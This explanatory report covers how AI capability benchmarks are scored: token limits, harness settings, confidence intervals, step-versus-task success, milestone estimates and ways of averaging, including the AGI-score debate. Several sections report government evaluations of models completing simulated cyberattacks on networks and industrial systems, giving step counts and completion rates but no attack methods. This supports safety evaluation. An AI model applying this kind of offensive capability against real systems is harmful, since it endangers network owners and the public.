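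AISI found that hacking and software engineering tasks that take people longer also need more tokens, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can handle. Newer models tend to make better use of extra tokens, so a low limit can also hide part of the progress from one model to the next.

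Somebody who plans to pay for 1 million tokens per task needs the success rate at 1 million, so testers shouldn't always use the highest limit they can afford. AISI also points out that too high a limit wastes money on tokens that add nothing. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing results over a range of budgets, so that readers can find the one that matches their own.

They also scored generously, counting the best of a model's answers even when the model had no feedback to show which one was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The same problem arises when testers divide a token budget among several attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long attempt succeeded 41.7% of the time, while ten attempts with a tenth of the tokens each produced at least one correct answer 60.6% of the time. The 60.6% figure is useful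 only to someone who can recognise the correct answer.

More reasoning can raise or lower a model's score. On ShellBench, eleven of the twelve models scored higher at their highest effort level than at their lowest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.8% to 48.9%, but Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 60.4% to 56.3%.

### One model, two harnesses

The choice of harness can affect individual models more than it affects the average across models, because the individual effects partly cancel out. Across the eleven models that Koc and colleagues tested in all five harnesses, the average pass rate ranged only from 42.9% in one harness to 45.2% in another. But GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in the Pi harness and lost to it by 7.6 points in Claude Code.

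*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, across about 52,000 runs, that the best harness varied with the model and the benchmark. The study also recorded whether each run ended normally and left a result that the benchmark could score. A crashed run and a wrong answer may both get zero, but the crash is much weaker evidence about whether the model could have solved the task.

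ARC-AGI-3 is a recent example of how much a score can depend on the harness. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a system has to discover by playing. Its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that it won 60% of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% in the organisation's standard harness and 99.9% in a harness with OpenAI's own settings.

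These two scores also come from different effort levels. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other at the "max" level, and 54.8% and 99.9% at the "high" level, so the harness changed the score by 36 to 45 points. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

Memory accounts for much of the difference. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's settings preserve its private reasoning between moves and summarise long conversations. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI's earlier investigation with GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public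 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text as before.

OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings its customers use. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize also says that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface. It now publishes scores both with and without these settings.

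Which score is fair depends on the claim. For comparing models, the standard harness has the advantage of testing them all under the same conditions, though those conditions may handicap some models more than others. The 99.9% score is more relevant for predicting how Astra will perform in a product that preserves its reasoning. It also seems better for comparing Astra with people, who had no notepad in ARC Prize's tests but could remember what they were thinking a move earlier.

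Neither argument justifies comparing scores from different harnesses. The results table in OpenAI's announcement lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in a footnote that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness, but not that Sol's score came from the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like figures, 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which still show a very large improvement.

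### How much evidence is there?

Even under fixed conditions, a success rate is only an estimate. If a system passes 50 of 100 tasks, another 100 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For a success rate p from n independent results, it is approximately

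$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 passes in 100, the interval runs from 40% to 60%. With 500 in 1,000, it runs from 47% to 53%.

The formula requires independent results, and repeated attempts at one task are not independent evidence about other tasks. The selective system always passes the same five of its ten tasks, so ten attempts at each also give 50 passes in 100. But the second to tenth attempts add no information about other tasks of the same kind, so as evidence about those tasks, the result is equivalent to five passes in ten. An exact calculation then gives an interval of 19% to 81%.

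Most systems are neither perfectly consistent nor equally good at every task. For M tasks with N attempts each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average pass rate as

$$\frac{v}{M} + \frac{q}{MN}$$

Here v measures how much the chance of success differs between tasks, and q measures how much results vary on the same task. Extra attempts at each task shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the average pass rate was 48%. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 2.5 points, but the correct figure was 7.3 points.

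For ShellBench, this reasoning suggests an interval of up to about 8 points either side of Astra's 62.5%, if the 100 tasks were a random sample of everyday requests. Treating its 4,500 attempts as independent would give only 1.4 points either side. The narrower interval is closer to the truth for someone interested only in those 100 tasks, because they can ignore the differences between tasks.

When the total number of attempts is fixed, adding tasks is usually better than repeating them. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with typical amounts of variation, 100 tasks with four attempts each give a 68% smaller standard error than 10 tasks with 40 attempts each. Some repetition is still necessary, because a single attempt per task can't distinguish a model that solves some tasks reliably from one that solves more tasks but less reliably.

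A comparison between two systems can be more precise than either system's own score if both attempt the same tasks. On the booking tasks in Milletarì and Kundu's comparison, the original Qwen model scored 53.4% and the retrained version 62.7%, each with a standard error of more than 3 points. The standard error of the 9.3-point difference was 1.1 points, because a task that was hard for one version was usually hard for the other.

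### No successes in ten attempts

If an agent fails all ten attempts at a task, its observed success rate is zero. The approximate formula then gives an interval of zero width, as if ten failures had settled the matter. A better approach is to find the highest true rate that could plausibly produce ten failures in a row. If the true rate is ρ, the chance of ten failures is (1 − ρ)¹⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

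$$\rho = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

If an agent fails all ten of its attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the same formula to limit the rate of false alarms from software that detects AI-written text. The 26% is an upper limit, not a best guess, but lower rates that would still matter in practice are easy to miss in ten attempts. An agent with a 10% success rate has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, yet a user who gave it 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

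For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit, so a model with no successes in 100 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), it takes 2,995 attempts without a success to bring the limit below one in a thousand. The limit matters most for safety findings based on a model not doing something dangerous.

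If all ten failed attempts were at one task, the limit applies only to the success rate on that task, but if each was at a different task, it applies to the average success rate across tasks of that kind. In the second case, the agent might still be perfectly reliable at a quarter of such tasks, if the sample happened to contain none of that quarter.

Partial credit can add information when the success count is zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replicated none of PaperBench's 20 papers. If the papers were a random sample, that count alone would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 14%. But its partial marks show it never came close. An agent that narrowly missed on every paper would also have a count of zero, but it would have a much better chance of succeeding on the next one.

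### What "cannot do" may mean

A report that an AI "cannot" do a task may mean that it has no realistic chance, that it succeeds too rarely for a small test to detect, or that it succeeds too rarely to be useful. It may also mean that the attempts ran out of tokens, or that the harness lacked something the model needed. More attempts help to distinguish rare success from no success. They don't help if the same token limit or harness stops every attempt, so testers have to vary those separately.

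On The Last Ones, the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Mythos Preview both levelled off before the limit of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps by then, but Sonnet 4.5's score was still low, and McFadyen and colleagues suggest that it had reached the limit of its capability. Sonnet 4.5's plateau is much stronger evidence of inability than a failure at 1 million tokens would be. However, this evidence comes from five attempts at one exercise in one kind of harness, and a different setup can change a score substantially. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings.

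## What do results on subtasks say about the whole task?

An AI that can do nine of the ten steps in a task will never complete the task if it always fails at the remaining step and nobody does that step for it. If it fails at different steps in different runs, its success rate on the whole task could be high or low, and scores for the separate steps may not be enough to calculate it.

### Ten steps at 90%

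Suppose that preparing an expense claim takes ten steps, all of them necessary, and that an agent completes each step in 90 of 100 runs. If failures at different steps are independent, the chance of completing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But the step scores don't show whether the failures are independent. Each step fails in ten runs, which makes 100 failures in all, and these can fall in very different ways:

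| How the failures fall | Runs with all ten steps complete |
|---|---|
| The same ten runs fail at every step | 90 of 100 |
| Failures at different steps are independent | about 35 of 100 |
| Every run fails at exactly one step | 0 of 100 |

If a tester knows only the separate rates, p₁ to pₙ, the chance of completing every step can lie anywhere between two bounds:

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_{i}(1-p_i)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all steps}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

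The success rate on the whole task can be no higher than the rate for the weakest step. It is lowest when the steps' failures overlap as little as possible. Ten steps at 90% give a range of 0% to 90%, which is too wide to be very informative. Ten steps at 99% give a range of 90% to 99%, so separate scores are much more informative when every step is close to perfect.

Failures at different steps fall in the same runs when they have a common cause. If one claim in ten consists of photographed receipts and the agent can't read photographs, it may fail every step of that claim and no step of the others. Each step then has a 90% success rate, and so does the whole task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of step-by-step testing, gives a similar example in which one hidden condition decides whether both steps of a two-step task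 succeed. The whole task therefore succeeds as often as either step does alone, and multiplying the two steps' success rates would underestimate how often that happens.

Errors carried forward have a similar effect. A misread receipt leads to a wrong match and then a wrong total, so the later steps score badly even if the agent would have done them well with the right figures. But failures spread out when steps compete for the same resource. For example, an agent that has time for only nine steps and skips a different one in each run never finishes a claim.

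Being able to fix mistakes can matter as much as the success rate on each step. Suppose failures are independent, and the agent notices each one and can redo the step without losing its earlier work. One spare try raises its chance of finishing from 35% to 70%, and two raise it to 89%. If the agent doesn't notice its mistakes, spare tries don't help.

When success at each step is rare, the chance of finishing the whole task depends heavily on how much progress a failure erases. If a task has four steps and an agent has a 10% chance of completing each one, a single pass through all four succeeds once in 10,000 times. In the model that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use, an agent with 20 tries at single steps has about a 0.15% chance of finishing this task if every failure sends it back to the start, and about a 13% chance if it keeps the steps it has completed.

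### Which step rates can be multiplied?

The chain rule of probability gives the chance of completing every step without assuming that failures are independent:

$$P(S_1,\dots,S_n) = P(S_1)\cdot P(S_2 \mid S_1)\cdots P(S_n \mid S_1,\dots,S_{n-1})$$

Each factor after the first is the chance that the agent completes a step given that it has completed all the earlier ones. Whether a test measures this depends on how the agent reaches the step. The tester can set the step as a self-contained exercise, such as matching ten tidy receipts to a short bank statement. The tester can also have a person do the earlier steps correctly and give the agent the resulting files, or start the agent at the beginning and see how far it gets unaided.

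In an invented example, an agent attempts a three-step claim 100 times without help. In separate tests, it does the second and third steps after a person has done the earlier ones.

| Step | Share of all runs that complete it | Share of runs that complete it after completing the previous step | Success rate after a correct start from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the receipts | 80% | 80% | 80% |
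| Match them to the statement | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| Submit a correct claim | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Product of the three | 14% | 30% | 48% |

The agent finishes 30% of its claims. Multiplying the rates in the middle column gives this figure because each rate covers only the runs that reached that step. Multiplying the shares of all runs gives 14%, which is too low because it counts early failures again at every later step. The last of those shares is already the success rate for the whole claim.

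The 48% is too high because the agent does better with a person's work than with its own. The receipts it collected itself might be complete but badly organised, or it might have used up most of its token budget collecting them. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues want an upper limit on an agent's success in real use, so they have to assume that the agent succeeds at least as often from a prepared start as it would after any history it could have in real use. They point out that the step tests don't check this assumption.

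Multiplying success rates to estimate performance on the whole task is least safe when each step was tested on its own. A step may be easier or harder in isolation than within the task, and the results don't show whether failures on different steps would occur in the same runs.

### Whole problems in SciCode

Scores on SciCode, a benchmark of programming problems from scientific research, show how far apart step results and whole-task results can be. Tian, Gao and colleagues (2024) divided 80 problems into 338 subproblems, each covering one piece of a program. A model solves a problem only if it gets every piece right. In the setting the researchers consider most realistic, the model receives no notes on the science and has to build on its own earlier code.

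The best model in that setting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26.0% of the subproblems but only 4.6% of the problems, or three of the 65 in the test set. GPT-4o was one percentage point behind on subproblems, at 25.0%, but solved only one problem. Deepseek-Coder-v2 did worse than GPT-4o on subproblems but solved two problems. The models' order on subproblems therefore didn't match their order on whole problems, though with so few problems solved, the differences could be luck.

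Tian and colleagues also gave three models correct code for the earlier steps. The models generally did better on a subproblem when they had more of this code to build on, but the trend reversed when they had more than nine earlier solutions.

Recent scores are much higher, partly because the original benchmark marked many correct answers as wrong. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) checked all 65 test problems and found 192 defects that could cause a correct solution to fail. One test of a helium calculation required more precision than standard computer arithmetic provides. The defects affected 54% of the subproblems but 91% of the problems, because a single faulty test can fail a whole problem. The researchers removed one problem with no unique answer, corrected the rest and tested twelve models in June and July 2026.

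| Model | Benchmark version | Notes on the science | Subproblems solved | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | No | 26.0% | 4.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | Yes | 35.4% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original | Yes | 58.2% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | Yes | 98.3% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Corrected | Yes | 97.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | Yes | 95.1% | 90.6% |
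| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | No | 82.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Corrected | No | 80.5% | 51.6% |

The corrections raised Sol's subproblem score by 40 points and its problem score by 69. Much of the gap between the original subproblem and problem scores therefore came from the marking.

The corrected scores also show that the number of whole problems a model solves depends on how its failures are spread across them. The percentages imply that Gemini 3.5 Flash failed 8 of the 287 subproblems, each in a different problem, and so failed 8 of the 64 problems. GPT-5.5 failed 14 subproblems but only 6 problems, because several of its failures fell in the same problems. Gemini therefore scores higher than GPT-5.5 on subproblems but lower on whole problems, though these are single runs and a difference of two problems is small.

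In the test that produced the 92.2% figure, Hu and colleagues gave the models notes on the science, and the code for each step could call on reference solutions to the earlier ones. The figure is therefore not quite a rate of unaided success. Without the notes, the three leading models that they retested solved 80–83% of subproblems but 52–66% of problems. Some of the failures occurred because the models couldn't put together derivations with many steps without the notes.

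### Estimating rare success from milestones

Multiplying step success rates is most attractive when a model almost never completes the whole task. If a task has three steps and a model has a 10% chance of completing each, it will complete the whole task about once in 1,000 runs, and there is a 90% chance that 100 full runs will include no successes. But 100 tests of each step would produce about ten successes per step, enough for a rough estimate. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this "milestone method" in 2024 for tests of dangerous capabilities.

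Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested milestone-based estimates of success on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could complete often enough to measure the true success rate. Each task had two to eight milestones. For every task, they ran 100 full attempts and 100 tests per milestone. They started each later test from one of the model's own successful runs up to that point, because a person's work can be easier to continue from.

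When a full attempt counted as a success only if the model got every milestone right in order, the method's estimates differed from the measured rates by about 4 percentage points on average, and nine of the ten measured rates fell within its margin of error. When only the final answer had to be right, all ten estimates were too low, by an average of 14 points, and seven of the measured rates fell outside the margin.

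| Task | Correct final answer in full attempts | Estimate from milestones | Estimate from expert help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly double a number | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Follow puzzles from file to file | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Run three linked number programs | 76% | 67% | 14% |
| Modify a program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The milestone estimates were too low because a model can reach the right answer without passing every milestone in the expected order. The chain rule still holds, but it gives only the chance of success by one route. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a natural order, and they expect larger errors on work such as debugging a large program, where people can fix the faults in many orders. Estimates that are too low are a serious problem in a safety test because they make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

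The estimates from expert help were far worse. In this method, which Phuong and colleagues proposed for milestones that a model can't pass, the model suggests several possible next actions and the tester ranks them by how probable the model considers them. An expert picks the first one that would make progress. If the expert picks number i on the list, the method counts the model's chance of taking that step unaided as

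$$\frac{1}{i(i+1)}$$

and multiplies these chances over the whole task. Even when the model's first suggestion is right, the formula gives a chance of only one half. Eight correct first suggestions in a row therefore give 1/256, or 0.4%, which is the estimate for the doubling task that GPT-3.5 completed 96% of the time. Adding trivial steps to a task would lower the estimate further without making the task any harder. The amount of help that a model needs may still be worth recording, but this formula doesn't turn it into a usable success rate.

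Testing milestones can also set an upper limit on risk when every test fails. Suppose a task has four milestones and an agent fails all ten tests of each. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many tries at single milestones the agent could then have in real use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the answer is at least 169 tries if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. The 40 failures can therefore be reassuring if the agent has to start over, but they are close to worthless if it doesn't. Both answers also assume that the task has no other route to completion. That assumption was false in the tests on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which is why the milestone estimates there were wrong.

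### Steps and completions on The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute has published results for both steps and full completions on The Last Ones, the simulated cyberattack described earlier. The attack's 32 steps fall into nine milestones, according to McFadyen and colleagues. Each agent starts with access to the simulated network, and the results show how far it gets without help.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the exercise, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave completion counts for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5. The latest published results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Each attempt in this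 table could use up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | not stated | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | not stated | 6 of 10 |
| Leading US models in the joint study | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

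The leading US models completed an average of 28.5 steps, or 89% of the total, but even the best two failed to finish three or four attempts in ten. UK AISI and CAISI don't say exactly which models the average covers. If it covers only the best two, their unsuccessful attempts ended at around step 22 on average.

An average of this kind can be a result that individual attempts rarely produce. The first version of Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps in its ten attempts, including 96 in its three full completions. The other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps. The overall average of 22 steps, ten short of the goal, is too low for the three full completions and somewhat too high for the rest.

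The newest models have since attempted a harder exercise, with stronger security and no route planted by its designers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 and 12 of 12. A setup error placed the models further inside the network than the testers intended, so these success rates don't show how often the models would have reached that starting point unaided.

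### Should testers report steps?

The best argument for reporting steps is that they can give early warning. Until the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, completion counts alone would have put Opus 4.6 at zero, the same as every weaker model before it. But Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, which showed that models could already get halfway through the attack. People who defend networks would want to know that before a model first completed the attack.

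Counting steps also gives a finer measure when attempts are expensive. Three completions in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so completions alone are not enough to say with confidence that the first Mythos Preview was better than Kimi K3. Step counts also use information from the unsuccessful attempts, and on that measure Mythos Preview was five steps ahead. They can also help developers find where an agent tends to stop.

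The argument against judging the whole task by its subtasks is that the missing step may be the hard one. The joint study also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that gives credit for each stage of an attack on software. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the last and most serious stage, which the leading models reached in about 20 of the 41 tasks. The 32% alone would mislead someone worried about that last stage.

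Early progress on a task can be a poor predictor of later progress. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11, then stalled. AISI notes that the step counts can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. Testing the model on the next step, with the earlier steps already completed, would help distinguish the two. If it succeeds, it has the skill for that step, and the stall comes from something earlier in the run.

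When a model gets stuck partway through a task, the later steps also go untested. The first version of Mythos Preview didn't complete a second exercise, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so AISI cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily show weakness with industrial equipment. The newer version completed the exercise in three of ten attempts.

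The number of steps an agent completed is most useful alongside the number of attempts that finished the whole task and a record of where the other attempts stopped. That record also shows whether the agent always stops at the same step, in which case a person might be able to do that step for it.

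## How should unequal tasks be weighted and averaged?

Benchmarks often combine tasks of very different sizes into one percentage, and every way of doing this gives each task a weight. A plain average weights all tasks equally, so a task that takes half an hour counts as much as one that takes a hundred hours.

### Three averages of the same results

Suppose an AI system attempts a benchmark of 100 tasks, which fall into three groups by the time they would take a person:

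| Human time per task | Number of tasks | Pass rate | Total human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 80 | 90% | 40 hours |
| Eight hours | 15 | 40% | 120 hours |
| A hundred hours | 5 | 0% | 500 hours |

The average can count each task equally, each group equally or each hour of human work equally:

$$\text{per task: } \frac{80(90)+15(40)+5(0)}{100} = 78\%$$

$$\text{per group: } \frac{90+40+0}{3} \approx 43\%$$

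$$\text{per hour: } \frac{40(90)+120(40)+500(0)}{660} \approx 13\%$$

The 78% is the chance that the system passes a task picked at random from this benchmark. It suits a user whose own tasks come in the same proportions. The 13% is the share of the benchmark's human working time taken up by tasks the system passes, so it is the best of the three for estimating how much of this work the system can do.

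The 43% average weights short, medium and long tasks equally. This stops the 80 short tasks from dominating the average, but the result depends on how the testers group the tasks. If they split the half-hour tasks into two groups, both with a 90% pass rate, the average rises to 55% even though the system's results on each task are unchanged.

The choice of average also affects which improvements look worthwhile. If the system learned to pass every half-hour task, its score per task would rise from 78% to 86%, while its score per hour would stay at about 13%. If it learned to pass one of the hundred-hour tasks instead, its score per task would rise by one point, but its score per hour would more than double, to 28%.

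The same choice arises whenever results are grouped. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, distinguishes averaging over documents from averaging over the fields in them. If a system reads all ten fields of an invoice correctly but only 45 of the 90 fields in a bank statement, it scores 75% averaged over documents and 55% averaged over fields. Lonkar treats these as answers to different questions and wants testers to say which average they are reporting.

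### Money, frequency and harm

Human working time is easy to record, but it may not be what a reader cares about. To weight tasks by frequency, testers need to know how often each kind comes up in the work they want to describe. If an office has 1,000 half-hour tasks, 20 eight-hour tasks and one 100-hour task each month, the system above would pass about 89% of them.

Weighting by money requires a value for each finished task. If the three kinds of task are worth $30, $800 and $20,000, the system earns about 6% of the money available on the benchmark. Prices also reflect local wages and how many people can do the work, so this percentage could change even if the system does not.

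Harm is the hardest to estimate, because testers need to know how much damage each kind of failure would do. Lonkar suggests considering how severe an error is, how likely somebody is to act on it, and whether anyone could detect or reverse it. The answers depend on how the system is used. A misread date is a nuisance in a search index but may be a legal problem if it sets a filing deadline.

In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied harm weights in a benchmark for software that turns documents into text and tables. They wrote a policy for how many points to deduct for each type of error. A critical error, such as a changed amount, must take at least ten points out of 100 off an otherwise correct page, while a harmless change, such as writing 1,250 as 1250, must take off none. They then had AI coding agents adjust the scoring program until it followed the policy more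 closely. In tests on formatting, the new program penalised critical errors heavily enough in 96% of cases, compared with 5% for the previous version of the benchmark.

Those tests show that the program follows the policy, but not that the policy is right. Doulcet and colleagues describe the policy as expert judgment and report the errors separately from the penalties so that users can recalculate the scores with their own penalties.

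### Why ten points can mean different things

If the system in the example learned to pass the tasks from shortest to longest, each of its first eight gains of ten points would represent five hours of human work. The gain from 80% to 90% would represent 80 hours, and the gain from 90% to 100% would represent 540 hours. On a chart of the percentage of tasks passed, these gains would all look the same size.

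*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Vaintrob, 2026) compares benchmark scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror. The choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, so a ten-point gain early on may represent much more or much less progress than a ten-point gain later. This distortion can mislead anyone who infers an acceleration or slowdown from the shape of a curve.

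One of Vaintrob's examples is FrontierMath, which has 300 problems. A 20-point jump means a model solved 60 more of them. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems require. Someone has to look at the problems to tell which.

Vaintrob thinks scores like these can support rough rankings and help people track milestones, but can't support claims that AI is "halfway" to some goal. Measures with natural units, such as the profit an agent makes or the time people save by working with an AI, are safer. Human working hours are also a natural unit, although a task that takes a person longer isn't always harder for an AI.

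A reader of the essay objected that the share of correct answers is a reasonable measure if people already use the test to judge one another, since such tests sort applicants into jobs passably well. But the tests work for people because those who score well tend to have other skills the job requires. An AI system with the same score may lack those skills.

Vaintrob doesn't claim to know how badly existing benchmarks distort measurements of progress, which remains an open question. The argument is a reason to be careful when interpreting the size of a gain, but it isn't evidence that any particular trend is wrong.

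### From full compensation to none

Weights determine how much each part counts. The type of average determines how far a strong part can make up for a weak one. An average is fully compensatory if a gain in one part can cancel an equal loss in any other part with the same weight. For scores s₁ to sₙ with equal weights, the three common means are:

$$\text{arithmetic} = \frac{s_1+\dots+s_n}{n} \qquad \text{geometric} = \sqrt[n]{s_1 \cdots s_n} \qquad \text{harmonic} = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{s_1}+\dots+\frac{1}{s_n}}$$

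The arithmetic mean is fully compensatory. The geometric mean penalises uneven scores, and the harmonic mean penalises them more. The minimum is simply the lowest score, so nothing can compensate for a weakness. For a system with two parts, they compare as follows:

| Scores of the two parts | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 and 10 | 50 | 30 | 18 | 10 |
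| 100 and 10 | 55 | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| 90 and 20 | 55 | 42 | 33 | 20 |

Adding ten points to either part of the 90-and-10 system has the same effect on the arithmetic mean. With the other three, improving the weaker part helps far more.

The right way to combine task scores depends on how the tasks relate to each other. The arithmetic mean suits separate jobs whose results add up, such as a pile of unrelated invoices. The geometric mean suits parts that multiply, as when one program doubles the output of another. The harmonic mean suits speeds. A driver who covers half the distance at 30 km/h and half at 60 km/h averages 40 km/h, because the slow half takes twice as long. The minimum suits a process whose overall result is limited by its weakest step.

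### Two scores for GPT-5

The choice between these averages was central to a dispute over how close AI is to human-level intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. It divides these abilities into ten domains, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, and weights each at 10%. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scores 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%, or 58% in the first version of the paper.

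GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from one session to the next. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a system with such a gap isn't general, and that an arithmetic mean hides the problem. The alternative he proposes uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

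$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The generalised mean equals the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p approaches −∞. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

#### Are equal weights justified?

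Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) replies that equal weighting is a claim that all ten abilities matter equally, not a neutral choice. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, but one that retains nothing cannot build on experience.

Reynolds would give more weight to abilities that are more central to intelligence. His evidence comes partly from studies of how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, and partly from judgments about which abilities depend on others. His illustrative weights are shown below, with each model's score in each domain as a share of full marks.

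| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Reynolds' weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% | 12% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% | 13% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% | 14% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% | 12% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% | 7% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% | 8% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% | 8% |
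| Speed | 30% | 30% | 6% |
| **Total with equal weights** | 27% | 57% | |
| **Total with Reynolds' weights** | 30% | 64% | |

These weights raise GPT-5's score by seven points. They also conflict somewhat with his argument, since they count memory storage for less than equal weights did. Human data are an uncertain guide here because people who reason well tend to have good memories too, while GPT-5 scores 70% for reasoning and 0% for memory storage.

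Equal weights for the domains also leave open how much each ability within a domain should count. Hendrycks and colleagues give planning 1% of the total, the same as skill with a mouse pointer, yet the two seem unlikely to matter equally to general intelligence. Equal weights are a reasonable convention when nobody has better ones, but a score of 57% based on them doesn't measure the distance to AGI. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, a companion article in AI Frontiers, sorts the advances that could add the missing points into routine engineering, breakthroughs and shifts that would reshape the field. These require very different amounts of progress, so the missing points are not equal steps towards AGI.

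#### Is a near-zero domain decisive?

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are. The harmonic mean can't be calculated, because it would mean dividing by zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a millionth of full marks, but the result depends heavily on the size of this substitute. Few tests can reliably tell an ability of 0% from one of 1%, yet if GPT-5 had scored 1% instead of 0% for memory storage, Fourati's measure would have risen from 24% to about 36%, while its arithmetic mean would have risen by a tenth of a percentage point.

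The result also depends on how testers divide up the abilities. Reynolds notes that the theory behind the ten domains treats storing and retrieving memories as one broad ability. If testers merged the two domains, GPT-5 would score 20% on the combined domain and would no longer have a zero in any domain. Its arithmetic mean would be 62% instead of 58%, while Fourati's measure would more than double, to about 55%.

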